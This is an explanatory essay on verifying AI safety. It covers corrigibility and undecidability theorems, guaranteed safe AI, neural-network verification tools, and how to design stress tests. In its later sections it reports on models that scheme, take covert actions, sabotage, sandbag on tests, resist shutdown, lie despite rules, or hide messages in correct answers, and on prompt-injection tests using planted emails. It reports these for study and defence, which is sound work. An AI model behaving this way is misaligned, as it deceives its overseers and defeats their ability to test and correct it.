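Here *M* is the sum of the weights, which is 41 in the example, and *γ* is the discount factor, or how much the next round counts compared with this one. If *γ* is 0.9, the right-hand side is 738, while the gaps are 8, 8 and 1. The condition holds only if *γ* is below 1/83, so the assistant must count the next round roughly 1% as much as the present one.

Choosing other weights doesn't help much. The theorem requires the four safety weights to be in decreasing order, so their sum is more than four times the fourth. Since the third gap is also smaller than the fourth weight, *γ* must be below 1/9 whatever weights the designer picks. According to the appendix, suitable weights exist for any *γ* below 1/3 in the most favourable case, but that figure includes only the effect of raising the fourth weight, not the effect of the three larger weights that must stay above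 it.

For larger values of *γ*, the appendix suggests limiting the size of each round's reward. But if every reward is between −*K* and *K*, no gap can exceed 2*K*, and the condition still fails for every *γ* of 1/2 or more.

Even where the condition holds, the bound soon becomes vacuous because it contains the sum 1 + 1/*γ* + 1/*γ*² + …, with one term for each round. When *γ* is 0.01, the sum is 101,010,101 after five rounds. With the example weights, the bound is then less than 1 only if the combined error is below about two billionths of a point, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for an assistant that plans a morning's work.

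One step in the appendix also doesn't follow as printed. The proof subtracts the largest possible effect of the later rounds in full, then continues as if it had multiplied that effect by the probability of failure. A reader can repair this, because the later rounds change only when the assistant's move in the current round changes. Nayebi posted the preprint in July 2025 and revised it that November. A version appeared in a workshop's proceedings in February 2026. In it, Nayebi thanks anonymous reviewers and refers readers to the online appendix for the proofs. Acceptance by a workshop is weak evidence that anyone checked the proofs line by line.

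None of this affects the one-step theorem, which a reader can verify from the two tables. If the developers want deference to outweigh the task, they could use the theorem to work out how far apart to set the weights.

### What undecidability rules out

Other theorems show limits on what anyone can verify. Rice's theorem (1953) concerns properties of what a program does, such as "never outputs a password", rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every possible program whether it has the property.

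Nayebi proves a similar result about corrigibility, for the case where an attacker may have rewritten the agent. The proof uses Alan Turing's discovery that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will finish. For any program *Z*, one can build an assistant that runs *Z* in the background and disables its own off switch if *Z* finishes. An algorithm that could always determine whether an assistant will ever disable its switch could therefore also determine whether every such *Z* finishes, which is impossible.

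For example, *Z* could search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. A perfect checker of assistants would then settle whether such a number exists, which mathematicians have tried and failed to do since the 18th century.

The developers of the office assistant can accept all this and still verify their product. The theorem is about a single checker for every possible agent, while theirs only has to check version 4.1, and they can write the program to make that easy. If no part of the program can change the notification settings, a simple inspection shows that it never mutes notifications.

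A checker can also avoid the problem by sometimes answering "don't know". It approves programs written in a form it can analyse and rejects the rest, including some that are safe. Such a checker can be right every time it approves a program without contradicting Rice's theorem. In 2009, researchers completed a machine-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, follows its specification. This was possible partly because they designed the system with the proof in mind.

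Nayebi lists three ways around the undecidability result: restrict the kinds of agent, accept statistical guarantees, or rely on layers of incentives, detection and response. Nayebi mainly pursues the last two and claims that safety can be checked efficiently over a limited number of steps. The proposition defines an agent as safe if it has zero probability of violating corrigibility within those steps. The checker in the proof runs the agent repeatedly and outputs "safe" if it estimates that probability to be below one quarter, so an agent that violates corrigibility in 10% of runs would usually pass.

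The proof therefore doesn't establish the proposition, and the proposition is probably false. An agent could pick random values for the variables in a logical formula and misbehave only if those values make the formula true. An efficient test for whether the probability of misbehavior is exactly zero would then reveal whether any values make the formula true, and most computer scientists believe that no efficient method can do this for every formula. The developers can still run the repeated trials, but these can only give a statistical estimate.

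### Recent claims that safety is unverifiable

Some recent papers draw much stronger conclusions from results of this kind. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no AI can be both genuinely general and certifiably safe over time. The paper is a preprint, so its proofs may not have had outside review.

One reply is that real computers are finite. Melo and colleagues argued in 2025 that if developers restrict an AI to a finite design that always halts, a checker can in principle examine all of its behaviour. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that this works for a single fixed system, but points out that the check may take far too long, since a memory of just one kilobyte has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states. Gumbau Mezquita also cites Trakhtenbrot's theorem against a guarantee covering all finite systems. The theorem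 shows that no algorithm can list every statement of a certain logic that is true in all finite structures. It does not rule out a guarantee about one system, which is what the office needs.

The part about self-modification is more relevant to alignment. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can always tell whether a safe system will still be safe after it next changes itself. This is a good reason not to let an assistant rewrite itself freely just because an earlier version was certified safe. But a company could refuse every update that fails a check, or accept only updates that come with a proof that a small program can verify. Gumbau Mezquita says that measures like these each give up some generality, speed or exactness.

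Whether that is too much to give up depends on what "general" means. Gumbau Mezquita requires a genuine AGI to be able to compute anything that a computer can compute and to modify itself without a fixed limit. Ordinary programming languages meet the first requirement, and people still verify particular programs written in them. The second requirement rules out lasting certificates. Many people would consider an AI general enough if it could do all the work of a research laboratory but its updates had to pass a review, though it would not count as an AGI under this definition.

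In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) claims to give five separate proofs that machine learning cannot produce perfectly safe AI. This paper is also a preprint, and Yao said the core theorems were still being checked in Lean. The assumptions include worst-case verification, under which a system counts as safe only if no possible input leads to catastrophic harm.

One of the five claims is that safe policies have measure zero, meaning that a policy picked at random has zero probability of being perfectly safe. But developers don't pick policies at random. Among all straight lines *y* = *ax* + *b*, those that pass through the origin also have measure zero, yet anyone can draw one by setting *b* to 0. Similarly, developers can add software that stops the assistant whenever a signed instruction arrives. To show that the claim prevents developers from making a safe policy, Yao would have to show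 that neither training nor design can produce one.

Yao also claims that checking safety is coNP-complete. Roughly, this means that it is as hard in general as showing that a logical formula is false for every setting of its variables. Trying every setting would take far too long for a large formula. But coNP-completeness describes the hardest cases, so a particular system may still be easy to check. Programs routinely solve large formulas from real engineering problems.

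Yao says that the result still holds when some error is allowed, but the symbol *ε* has two meanings. In one place it is the share of inputs on which the system is unsafe, and in another it is how far someone may disturb an input. Random tests can estimate the share of unsafe inputs under the conditions of the test, but they can't establish that every small disturbance is harmless, so a reader has to check which meaning a theorem uses.

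Another theorem concludes that the permissible alignment error falls to zero as capability grows without limit, but Yao's assumptions already include nearly the same statement. The theorem's own conditions are that society tolerates less risk as capability rises and that more error never means less risk. These conditions don't imply the conclusion, because tolerance could fall towards 1% without ever going below it. To reach the conclusion, the proof sketch also assumes that potential damage has no upper limit. Even with that assumption, the theorem doesn't give a permissible error for any actual system.

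The argument meant to tie the five proofs together is informal. Yao argues that people use machine learning because they can't write down all the rules, but that teaching a rule safely takes a comprehensive set of examples, which only someone who knew the whole rule could provide. The weak step is the need for comprehensive examples. Models often handle cases their examples left out, which is why learning is useful. But they sometimes fail on those cases, so the argument is a fair reason to doubt that training alone will make a system perfectly safe, though it doesn't prove that training can't.

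Both authors have a stronger case against developers who promise a universal safety checker, or who intend to verify whatever system training happens to produce. The usual reply, that people can design a system to be verifiable, helps only developers who do so. Nayebi remarks that real-world systems rarely restrict what an agent can express. The office assistant's developers could write its signature checker as a short program meant for verification, but the language model that decides what to order was trained, and nobody chose its billions of weights to make a proof easier.

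## Carrying a proof over to a trained system

A proof about the office assistant's signature checker describes something close to the code that runs. To prove something about the language model beside it, or about the office, someone has to start from a simplified mathematical description and then show that it fits the real model or office.

A correct theorem can give less protection than people expect. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that anyone who could read messages encrypted with his new method could also factor a very large number, which nobody knows how to do in a reasonable time. But the theorem protects only against an attacker who just intercepts messages. An attacker who can get the key's owner to decrypt a few specially chosen messages can use the answers, and the argument in Rabin's proof, to factor the number and find the key.

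*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of powerful AI should provide a quantitative safety guarantee with three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification, or a bound on the probability that it fails to, assuming the world model is right.

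### A tank that must not overflow

Suppose the company's building has a water tank 100 cm deep, and a small neural network controls the pump. Each minute the network reads the level *h* and adds *u(h)* cm of water, while the pipes drain at least 2 cm.

- **World model:** after a minute, the level is at most *h* + *u(h)* − 2.
- **Specification:** the level never exceeds 100.
- **Verifier:** it has to show that *u(h)* ≤ 102 − *h* for every *h* from 0 to 100.

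If the inequality holds and the tank's level starts at or below 100 cm, the level is still at most 100 cm a minute later, and therefore after every later minute.

Suppose the sensor reads 3 cm too low. When the tank is full, the network receives a reading of 97, may add 5 cm, and leaves the level at 103, even though every step of the proof is still correct. The developers can repair the world model by allowing the true level to be up to 3 cm above the reading *r*. The network may then add at most 99 − *r* cm, or 2 cm once the reading passes 97. The tank fills more slowly near the top, but the guarantee covers every error up to 3 cm.

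*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* explains that a world model has to be right but does not have to be exact. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true without giving the temperature. Supporters of the approach call this sound overapproximation.

Some errors fall outside any margin. If leaves block the pipes, nothing drains and the world model is false. A runtime monitor, which compares what happens with what the model allows, could detect this and cut off the pump. But it can do so only after the water has failed to drain, so the tank needs enough spare room for the water that arrives in the meantime.

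Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for the remaining doubt. If the world model is wrong with probability at most *ε* at each step, a policy that is provably safe for *n* steps in the model should be safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − *ε*)*ⁿ*.

If *ε* is one in a million per minute, that comes to 99.86% over a day but only 59% over a year. Developers can give a guarantee for a short period and renew it, though they still need evidence for *ε*.

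The company can also avoid analysing the network by adding a few lines of code between the network and the pump that reduce any request above 102 − *h* to 102 − *h*. The same theorem would then hold for any network. The framework allows this because the verifier may check an AI's outputs instead of the AI itself.

### From a water level to "cause no serious harm"

Now suppose a clinic uses the office assistant to order supplies, and asks that it cause no serious harm. The code between the assistant and the suppliers would have to recognise a harmful order. Whether an order for half the usual amount of insulin is harmful depends on the patients, the stock and how soon another supplier could deliver.

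"Harm" also needs a baseline. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme, gives the example of limiting the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what would happen if the system did nothing. By that measure, an assistant that forgets the insulin harms nobody, because patients would also have gone without it had the assistant done nothing. The clinic could instead compare the assistant with its previous pharmacist, but then the definition of harm would depend on how good that pharmacist was.

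A proxy is easier to write down. The clinic might forbid any order that differs by more than 20% from the last one. In a normal month this would catch most typing errors, but in an outbreak it would block orders that patients need. An assistant rewarded for saving money could also cut each monthly order by 20%. After six months the clinic would receive about a quarter of its usual supply (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26), and no order would have broken the rule. Dalrymple and colleagues warn about this effect, known as Goodhart's law, in which a measure that tracks harm well in ordinary conditions can stop tracking it once a system optimises against it.

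| Part | Tank | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| World model | One inequality about water | Patients, stocks, suppliers and how staff react |
| Specification | At most 100 cm | "No serious harm", with a baseline and a threshold |
| Verifier | Checks one inequality over one range | Has nothing exact to check until the other two parts exist |

The clinic could ask the assistant never to place an order it believes to be harmful. That would require a reliable way to read the assistant's beliefs, which the builder in the diamond vault game was looking for. The developers could instead learn a specification from people's choices, but Dalrymple and colleagues note that even an unlimited amount of most kinds of data fits several different reward functions.

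The developers could prove narrower properties, for example that the assistant never orders a drug missing from an approved list, or that it always reorders before the recorded stock falls below a week's supply. They would still have to argue informally how much of "no serious harm" these properties cover.

### What tools can prove about neural networks

Once a specification is exact, a verification tool takes the network, a range of inputs and a condition on the outputs. It either proves that the output meets the condition for every input in the range, finds an input for which it doesn't, or runs out of time.

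Many networks use an operation called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. A verification tool might need to prove that a network computing ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*) never outputs more than 1.5 for *x* between −1 and 1. Each term can reach 1, so adding the two limits gives 2, which is too loose. The tool then splits the range at 0. On each side, one of the terms is 0, so the output is at most 1. Every ReLU whose input could have either sign may need a split like this, and 300 of them could produce 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, cases. The best tools calculate tighter limits to skip most of the splits.

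Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report how seven tools performed on cloud computers of equal cost. The winner, α,β-CROWN, used a machine with one graphics processor. On the 16 sets of problems in the main track, it proved 1,493 properties and found counterexamples to another 1,082. (The organisers' website, VNN-COMP's *International Verification of Neural Networks Competition*, gave 24–25 July 2026 as the dates of the next contest.)

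| Network | Property | Weights | Time limit per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | Reworded sentences keep their label | 4,000 | 20 seconds |
| Aircraft collision warnings | Advice meets set conditions across ranges of flight positions | 13,000 | 116 seconds |
| Small vision transformer | Tiny pixel changes leave the label alone | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds |
| Classifier for 100 kinds of object | Tiny pixel changes leave the label alone | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds |

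These are the sizes of the networks entered, and the tools did not solve every problem. The largest entry was an image classifier with 138 million weights, and its properties covered changes ranging from a single pixel to the whole image.

The vision transformer is the closest of these to a language model, because both are transformers. Its designers cut it to two or three layers to make verification feasible, and it labels only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. A language model with 7.6 billion weights is 100,000 times as large.

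Most of the image properties are also local. A proof that one photograph of a cat keeps its label when the pixels change slightly doesn't apply to another photograph. The aircraft networks are more like the tank, because they have only five inputs and the conditions cover whole regions of the input space.

For the text classifier, the property to be proved involves language. One version recognises when a user is asking whether a chatbot is a robot. Its designers reworded each question, used a separate language model to turn the sentences into lists of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained the results. The tool then tries to prove that the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box. A new rewording could fall outside the box, and the proof does not cover the language model that produces the numbers.

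Verifiers can also be wrong. On the main track, the organisers recorded 62 results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, 55 of them from a tool that relies on sampling. They also found counterexamples that broke a condition on one machine but not on another, because computers round numbers differently. When they accepted counterexamples within a tolerance of one millionth, another 433 claimed proofs counted as errors, although the winner still had none. Kaulen and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to produce a proof for each property they claim to have verified, so that a separate program can check it.

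Randomised smoothing gets around the limit on size by never looking inside the network. It adds random noise to an image many times and takes the most common label. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that if the noise has standard deviation *σ* and one label appears with probability *p* above one half, no change to the image smaller than

*R* = *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares. With *σ* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, *R* is about 0.64.

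On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the method gave 49% of test images both the right label and a guarantee against changes smaller than 0.5. A change of 0.5, spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 numbers in an image, shifts each number by about a third of one brightness step out of 255. Each guarantee took 100,000 noisy copies of the image and holds with 99.9% confidence, because *p* is only estimated from those copies. The guarantee covers only the majority vote over noisy images, so a developer who deploys the original network without the noise loses it.

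### Proofs as evidence of understanding

Programmers disagreed about proofs long before anyone tried to verify a neural network. Edsger Dijkstra often pointed out that testing can reveal bugs but can't show that there are none. In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis replied that mathematicians trust a theorem because other people read its proof, retell it and use it, and that nobody would do this for thousands of lines of program verification. Donald Knuth once warned a colleague that he had only proved some code correct and had not tried it.

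Researchers at MIRI, including Nate Soares, later valued proofs for a different reason. Trying to write one would show them where their understanding was incomplete. They thought that people who couldn't say precisely what a reliable agent would do, even with unlimited computing power, did not yet understand what they were trying to build. They did not expect a theorem to guarantee that a real AI would behave well.

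An engineer can answer that people built good bridges for centuries without a theory of materials, and that loading a bridge reveals weaknesses nobody thought to model. Dalrymple and colleagues use bridges to argue for theory, noting that about a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade after engineers understood the theory better. Better steel and regular inspections presumably helped too, so the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from theory.

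*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) presents a way to measure this kind of understanding. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues trained small transformers to pick the largest of several numbers, then proved lower bounds on their accuracy. Running a network on every input proves such a bound without any insight into the network, but with four numbers from 0 to 63 it takes about 17 million runs. A shorter proof has to use some account of how the network works, for example that it attends most to the largest number and copies it.

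"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" tested 102 proof strategies on networks trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the network, and more faithful accounts of its workings gave tighter bounds on its performance. An account that shortens a proof without loosening the bound has therefore captured something real about the network. The main obstacle was small, patternless errors that added up from one part of the network to the next. This is worrying for larger models, because even a transformer trained on one simple task had enough of these errors to loosen the bounds.

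### Does the difficulty only move?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing software, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that using a world model, a specification and a verifier only shifts the problem to convincing people that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather developers spent the time listing what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't. Hatfield-Dodds also objects that even a small language model is far too big for verification tools, and that proofs which treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact don't apply to the real system. The rounding trouble at the competition supports the last point, although some tools account for rounding.

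*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes at length from a critique by Andrew Dickson, who uses the Perseverance rover as an example. Engineers verified that the rover's landing software would run as designed, but they proved nothing about the landing itself, which a faulty transistor could still have ruined.

Defenders accept that their guarantees are about a model, but reply that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and that theirs are written down where people can inspect them. This is an advantage for the tank, because a plumber can check whether the pipes drain 2 cm a minute but could not easily find that assumption in the results of 1,000 successful trials. The advantage shrinks as the model grows. A world model of the clinic might contain 10,000 such statements, and its readers could miss a false one, just as the reviewer missed the harmful line in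 the mail settings.

The objection about the size of language models is weaker when developers design a system to be verified. The code that limits the pump works for a network of any size. It also addresses Dalrymple and colleagues' worry about models that recognise tests, because code like this blocks forbidden actions whatever the model's motives, provided the developers can define those actions and the model can't bypass the code.

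Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, it must be possible to predict the world well enough for a guarantee. But a guarantee has to cover every plan the AI might try, while the AI only needs to predict the effects of the plan it carries out. The AI's predictions might also come from a network that nobody can interpret, in which case people might not be able to use them in a proof.

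The two sides have disagreed most sharply about machines that make DNA. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed that such machines should have to prove their products safe for people. Hatfield-Dodds replied that this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests a more modest check of whether any of a virus's proteins could get it into a human cell. This check would also reject some useful gene therapies, because its safety margin is wide. If researchers could make it reliable, it would support a claim about viruses infecting people. It would not show that the DNA is safe in general, since a virus that destroys crops could still pass.

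Dickson also asks how a buyer can know that the machine they have is the one described in the proof. The post proposes combining cryptographic authentication with tamper-resistant hardware. Ammann's plan still lists this as an open problem and notes that existing methods need further work before they suit this purpose.

The post concedes that natural language is too open for a formal specification of a safe chatbot, and recommends the approach for power grids, supply chains and similar systems that people understand well. Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification and objects mainly to exaggerated claims for it. The two sides still disagree about whether the useful middle ground is large enough to justify a major investment.

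### When machines write the proofs

Until recently, writing a proof took too much work for most projects. The seL4 operating system kernel has fewer than 10,000 lines of code, and its proof took roughly 20 person-years. AI systems can now do much more of this work. Nobody has to trust the AI that writes a proof because, as Dalrymple and colleagues note, a program of a few hundred lines can check the proof.

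Proofs that took little effort to produce would make verification practical for ordinary software, and would let developers prove a property again after every update. The need for verification is also growing, because AI can write code faster than people can carefully review it. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line program, work that would have taken a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks.

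They still have to review which properties the proofs establish. Suppose the developers of the office assistant ask an AI agent for a signature checker and a proof that it never accepts an invalid signature. The agent could write a program that rejects every signature. The proof would be short and correct, but staff could not stop the assistant because the checker would reject their shutdown instructions too. Requiring the checker to accept every valid signature rules out this program. But an outsider could still copy last month's signed shutdown instruction and send it again, because its signature is valid. The developers therefore also need to require that each instruction works only once.

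Ammann expects trust to depend mostly on specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the search for proofs. AI can help people examine these by suggesting counterexamples. But if it also writes the world model and the specification and nobody checks them, an error or a deliberate omission could go undetected through every later proof. The post defending the approach therefore advises against fully automating the world model.

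An AI could also hide a message in a correct answer. If 1,024 programs all meet the specification, the AI's choice among them can carry 10 bits of information. The post suggests requiring a proof that the answer is the only acceptable one, so that the AI can only give it or withhold it. That may work for a question with a single numerical answer, but it would be very hard for most software, because there are so many ways to write the same program. The post therefore also suggests limiting how much information the choice can carry.

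Proofs that take little effort to produce are less useful for verifying the trained model itself. Nobody can yet state "leaves the shutdown channel alone" as a property of a language model's weights, so there is no theorem for a machine to prove.

Britain's Safeguarded AI programme has changed direction partly because of this progress in AI. The research agency ARIA, which funds the programme, set out to show that AI could run physical systems such as power grids under mathematical guarantees. It also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through software that checks its outputs. Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes that AI advanced faster than expected and that timely international agreement has become less likely. The programme moved £18 million from training specialised models to building tools that any capable AI can use for modelling and proof.

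ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists total backing of £59 million for the programme, which ends in late 2027. ARIA has cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems, though the first-round projects will run to their scheduled end. It is now funding eight projects in cybersecurity. ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of better security, not to any failure of the original method. But the new work is mostly on software, where Dickson's objection about the physical world is weakest.

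One aim of the cybersecurity projects is to contain AI agents. A verified container could guarantee that no command from the office assistant's language model ever changes the notification settings, whatever training has done to the model's weights. The developers would still have to list every other way the assistant could keep a shutdown instruction from arriving.

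## Designing and reporting a stress test

Testers can try to bring about each of the ways in which the office assistant could keep a shutdown instruction from arriving. For other people to rely on the result, the developers need to do six things:

1. Derive the tests from the threat model.
2. Tell the testers how the defence works.
3. Keep the testers separate from the people who built it.
4. Decide beforehand what counts as a failure.
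5. Run the same tests on a model with a known flaw.
6. Report the effort, the failures and the conditions that nobody tested.

### From threats to tests

The testers can start from what the outsider in the developers' claim might want. They should also consider what the assistant might do by itself, because the company needs to know that the assistant won't interfere with the instruction.

| Threat | Test | Failure |
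|---|---|---|
| An outsider wants the assistant to ignore staff | Plant texts in emails and files that it reads during a job, then send a signed instruction | It takes another step in the job |
| An outsider wants to halt the assistant | Plant unsigned instructions and copies of old signed ones | It stops |
| The assistant does better if no instruction arrives | Give it long jobs in which it could change the mail settings | An instruction arrives late or not at all |

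A team that skips this step tends to use whatever attacks are easy to collect. It might download 10,000 prompts that people have used to get dangerous advice out of chatbots. If the assistant resists them all, the team has learned almost nothing about shutdown.

### Why testers have to know the defence

Suppose the developers add a filter that removes suspicious text from incoming email. They test it on 500 attack texts written before the filter existed, and 5 (1%) get through. Then they explain the filter to two testers, who write 50 new texts, and 20 (40%) get through. The relevant result is 40%, because the claim is about an outsider who knows the design, and the 1% applies only to attackers who don't know about the filter.

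An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the particular defence it targets. Work on image classifiers shows how misleading a test without adaptive attacks can be. A change to a photograph too slight for a person to notice can make a classifier mislabel it, and by 2018 researchers had proposed many defences. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner re-examined nine defences from a single conference, all of which their developers had claimed were robust against attackers with full access to the model.

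Seven of the nine defences interfered with the way standard attacks search for a harmful change, but the harmful changes still existed. New attacks designed for these seven defeated six completely and one partly. Four of the seven, tested on their own, classified none of the attacked images correctly. Two others classified 5% and 9% correctly, and the last 55%. The attacks stayed within the limits that each defence's designers had set for the attacker.

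The other two defences, which trained the classifier on attacked images, did not have this weakness, but their classifiers still labelled only 47% and 15% of attacked images correctly.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also list signs that an attack is failing for the wrong reason. An attacker who can change an image without limit should always succeed, and one who can see inside the model should do at least as well as one who can't. The office testers can make similar checks. If they switch off the signature checker, rewrite the assistant's instructions and still can't make it ignore a shutdown, something is probably wrong with the test.

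Some researchers later treated the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) objects that the five signs don't cover every case, so passing the checklist is not conclusive. Like a fixed set of attacks, a fixed checklist doesn't adapt to new defences.

Research on language models points the same way: in Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, detection methods that mostly worked on simple flawed models failed once the people making the models tried to defeat them. (The lead author is Jordan Taylor, not the Jessica Taylor who devised quantilizers.)

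### Separate testers and a fixed criterion

The people who built a defence know it best, but they have reasons to stop looking for flaws early. They may also miss an attack during testing because they didn't think of it when designing the defence.

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their internal alignment tests on each other's public models. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), who did Anthropic's half, explain in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that designing such tests involves too many choices for any single team to explore.

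Outside testers usually have less access to a model than its developer does. Anthropic's team could not use tests that required reading the private reasoning of OpenAI's models, and it left out o3-pro because that model didn't work with its software. Bowman and colleagues report both gaps and note that they tested the models without some of the safeguards around ChatGPT. They also say the absolute scores aren't meaningful, because they depend on 250 fairly arbitrary starting prompts. A reader can use the scores to compare models roughly, but not to estimate how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use.

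The office assistant's developers can narrow the gap by giving outside testers the design documents, source code and logs. They already have a threshold for the claim about attacks, but they also need to agree with the testers on a rule for doubtful cases. For example, the rule should settle whether it counts as a further step in the job if the assistant finishes saving a file after the instruction arrives. They need to agree on this before they see the log, because developers who decide afterwards will be tempted to say it doesn't count.

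Taylor and colleagues appointed a referee for their exercise, in which investigators had to pick out the flawed models from a set of five. To win, the investigators had to put the probability of a flaw at 90% or more for every flawed model and at 50% or less for every harmless one, so accusing every model would have lost the game. They also had to support each accusation with evidence that scored at least 4 out of 7 for clarity.

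### A model with a known flaw

Finding nothing wrong with version 4.1 means little if the same tests would also find nothing wrong with a version that resists shutdown. The developers can check this by training such a version and running the tests on it. Researchers use the term "model organism" for a model trained to have a known flaw, by analogy with the flies and mice that biologists study.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) uses five pairs of models built from Qwen3-8B, a small language model. One model in each pair has a flaw that appears only when its instructions suggest there is little oversight. In one pair, the flawed model argues against shutting down or replacing an AI system and presents this as a practical concern. Its partner was trained on the same user messages, but with well-behaved answers, so if a test can tell the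 two apart, the reason can't simply be that only one had extra training.

The office developers could make ten such pairs and give the testers all twenty models in random order. The test's sensitivity is the share of flawed models the testers flag, and its false alarm rate is the share of clean models they flag.

The test environments need checking too. In the talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, says the researchers do this by running a "saint", an agent strictly instructed never to lie or cheat, and a "devil", instructed to do so whenever possible. If the saint fails, the task may be impossible to do honestly. If the devil's behaviour isn't scored as cheating, the environment may be confusing the model or the scoring may be wrong.

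### Training a model not to deceive

OpenAI and Apollo Research stress-tested a method for making models less deceptive. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines scheming as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. Current models rarely have such long-term plans, so the researchers measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to the task.

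Deliberative alignment gives the model a short set of rules, the first of which bans covert actions and strategic deception. The researchers collected examples in which the model reasoned about the rules and then followed them. They trained it on those examples without showing it the rules, so that it had to learn them, and then rewarded it for good behaviour in similar situations. The model could complete the core training tasks only by secretly breaking a rule. Because it could have received a perfect score on these tasks by refusing everything, the researchers added nearly identical tasks that it could complete honestly.

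The tests were deliberately different from the training. Different researchers used different methods to build the 26 evaluations, which included more than 180 environments. The evaluations covered sabotage, cheating on tasks, deliberate underperformance and other behaviour that the training tasks did not include.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
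| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Deception in conversations that resemble real use | 31.4% | 14.2% |

Covert actions fell by a factor of about 30 on tasks very unlike the training, which is a large improvement. In conversations that resemble real use, deception fell by only about half. OpenAI cautions that it measured the two differently and does not fully understand why deception fell less, though models recognising some of the tests may be part of the reason. A company deciding whether to deploy a model for ordinary work should pay particular attention to the smaller reduction, because it was measured in conversations closer to those its staff would see.

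The covert action rates also depend on what the researchers counted. About six people spent several days reading the reasoning behind every action the tests flagged, and kept only the cases in which the model plainly meant to deceive. Hobbhahn estimates that a looser count would roughly double the rates. The strict count is a cautious way to show that models deceive, since a sceptic can't blame the result on confusion, but it is a lenient test of whether training has made a model safe, because every doubtful case counts as a pass. A test report should give both counts.

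Some of the remaining failures are more worrying than the 0.4% rate might suggest. In some, the model reasoned as if it had never seen the rules. In others, it cited the ban on deception and lied anyway. Very rarely, it misquoted the rule as an instruction to lie.

The researchers then ran two harder tests. They trained o4-mini to have a secret goal of sabotaging GPT-5, which was hypothetical at the time, then applied the method to see whether it removed the goal. Afterwards, the model sabotaged GPT-5 much less often, and when it did, it tended to announce what it was doing. But The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that prompts designed to bring back the hidden behaviour succeeded.

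The other test measured whether the improvement would survive further training. After the model was trained on coding tasks, using more than 100 times as much computation as the original method, its rate of covert actions rose from 0.3% to 0.8%, and the share of cases in which it cited the rules fell from 81.5% to 65.8%. Most of the improvement survived, but a developer who keeps training a model would have to repeat the tests.

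Two features of the design limit how far the results extend. Hobbhahn calls this test the easy case, because nobody trained or told the models to resist the method. The testers were also only partly independent. OpenAI did most of the model training and Apollo led the evaluations, but Apollo also built the training environments, and the two teams shared the training and test data. In return, Apollo got about six months of access to the models' hidden reasoning, access that Anthropic's team did not have in its exchange with OpenAI.

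### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team plants a flaw in a model and another tries to find it without knowing what it is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 game in which Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit faults in how it earned rewards and to conceal that objective. Three of the four investigating teams found the objective.

Taylor and colleagues made the task harder by adding harmless models. Their game was about sandbagging, which means concealing an ability during a test. The red team made five models and trained two of them to do badly on some tasks unless a password was present. With the password, each sandbagger had to improve by at least 10 percentage points on one of the tasks, which proved that it still had the ability. The other three models were harmless but had odd habits, such as using too many double negatives.

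The blue team, which investigates, had 160 person-hours and could talk to the models and examine their internal activity. It classified only one of the five correctly, because it missed a sandbagger and accused all three harmless models. It then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct worked example restored a sandbagger's full performance, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too, and the team ended up classifying two of the five correctly, compared with an average of two and a half for guessing by coin flip.

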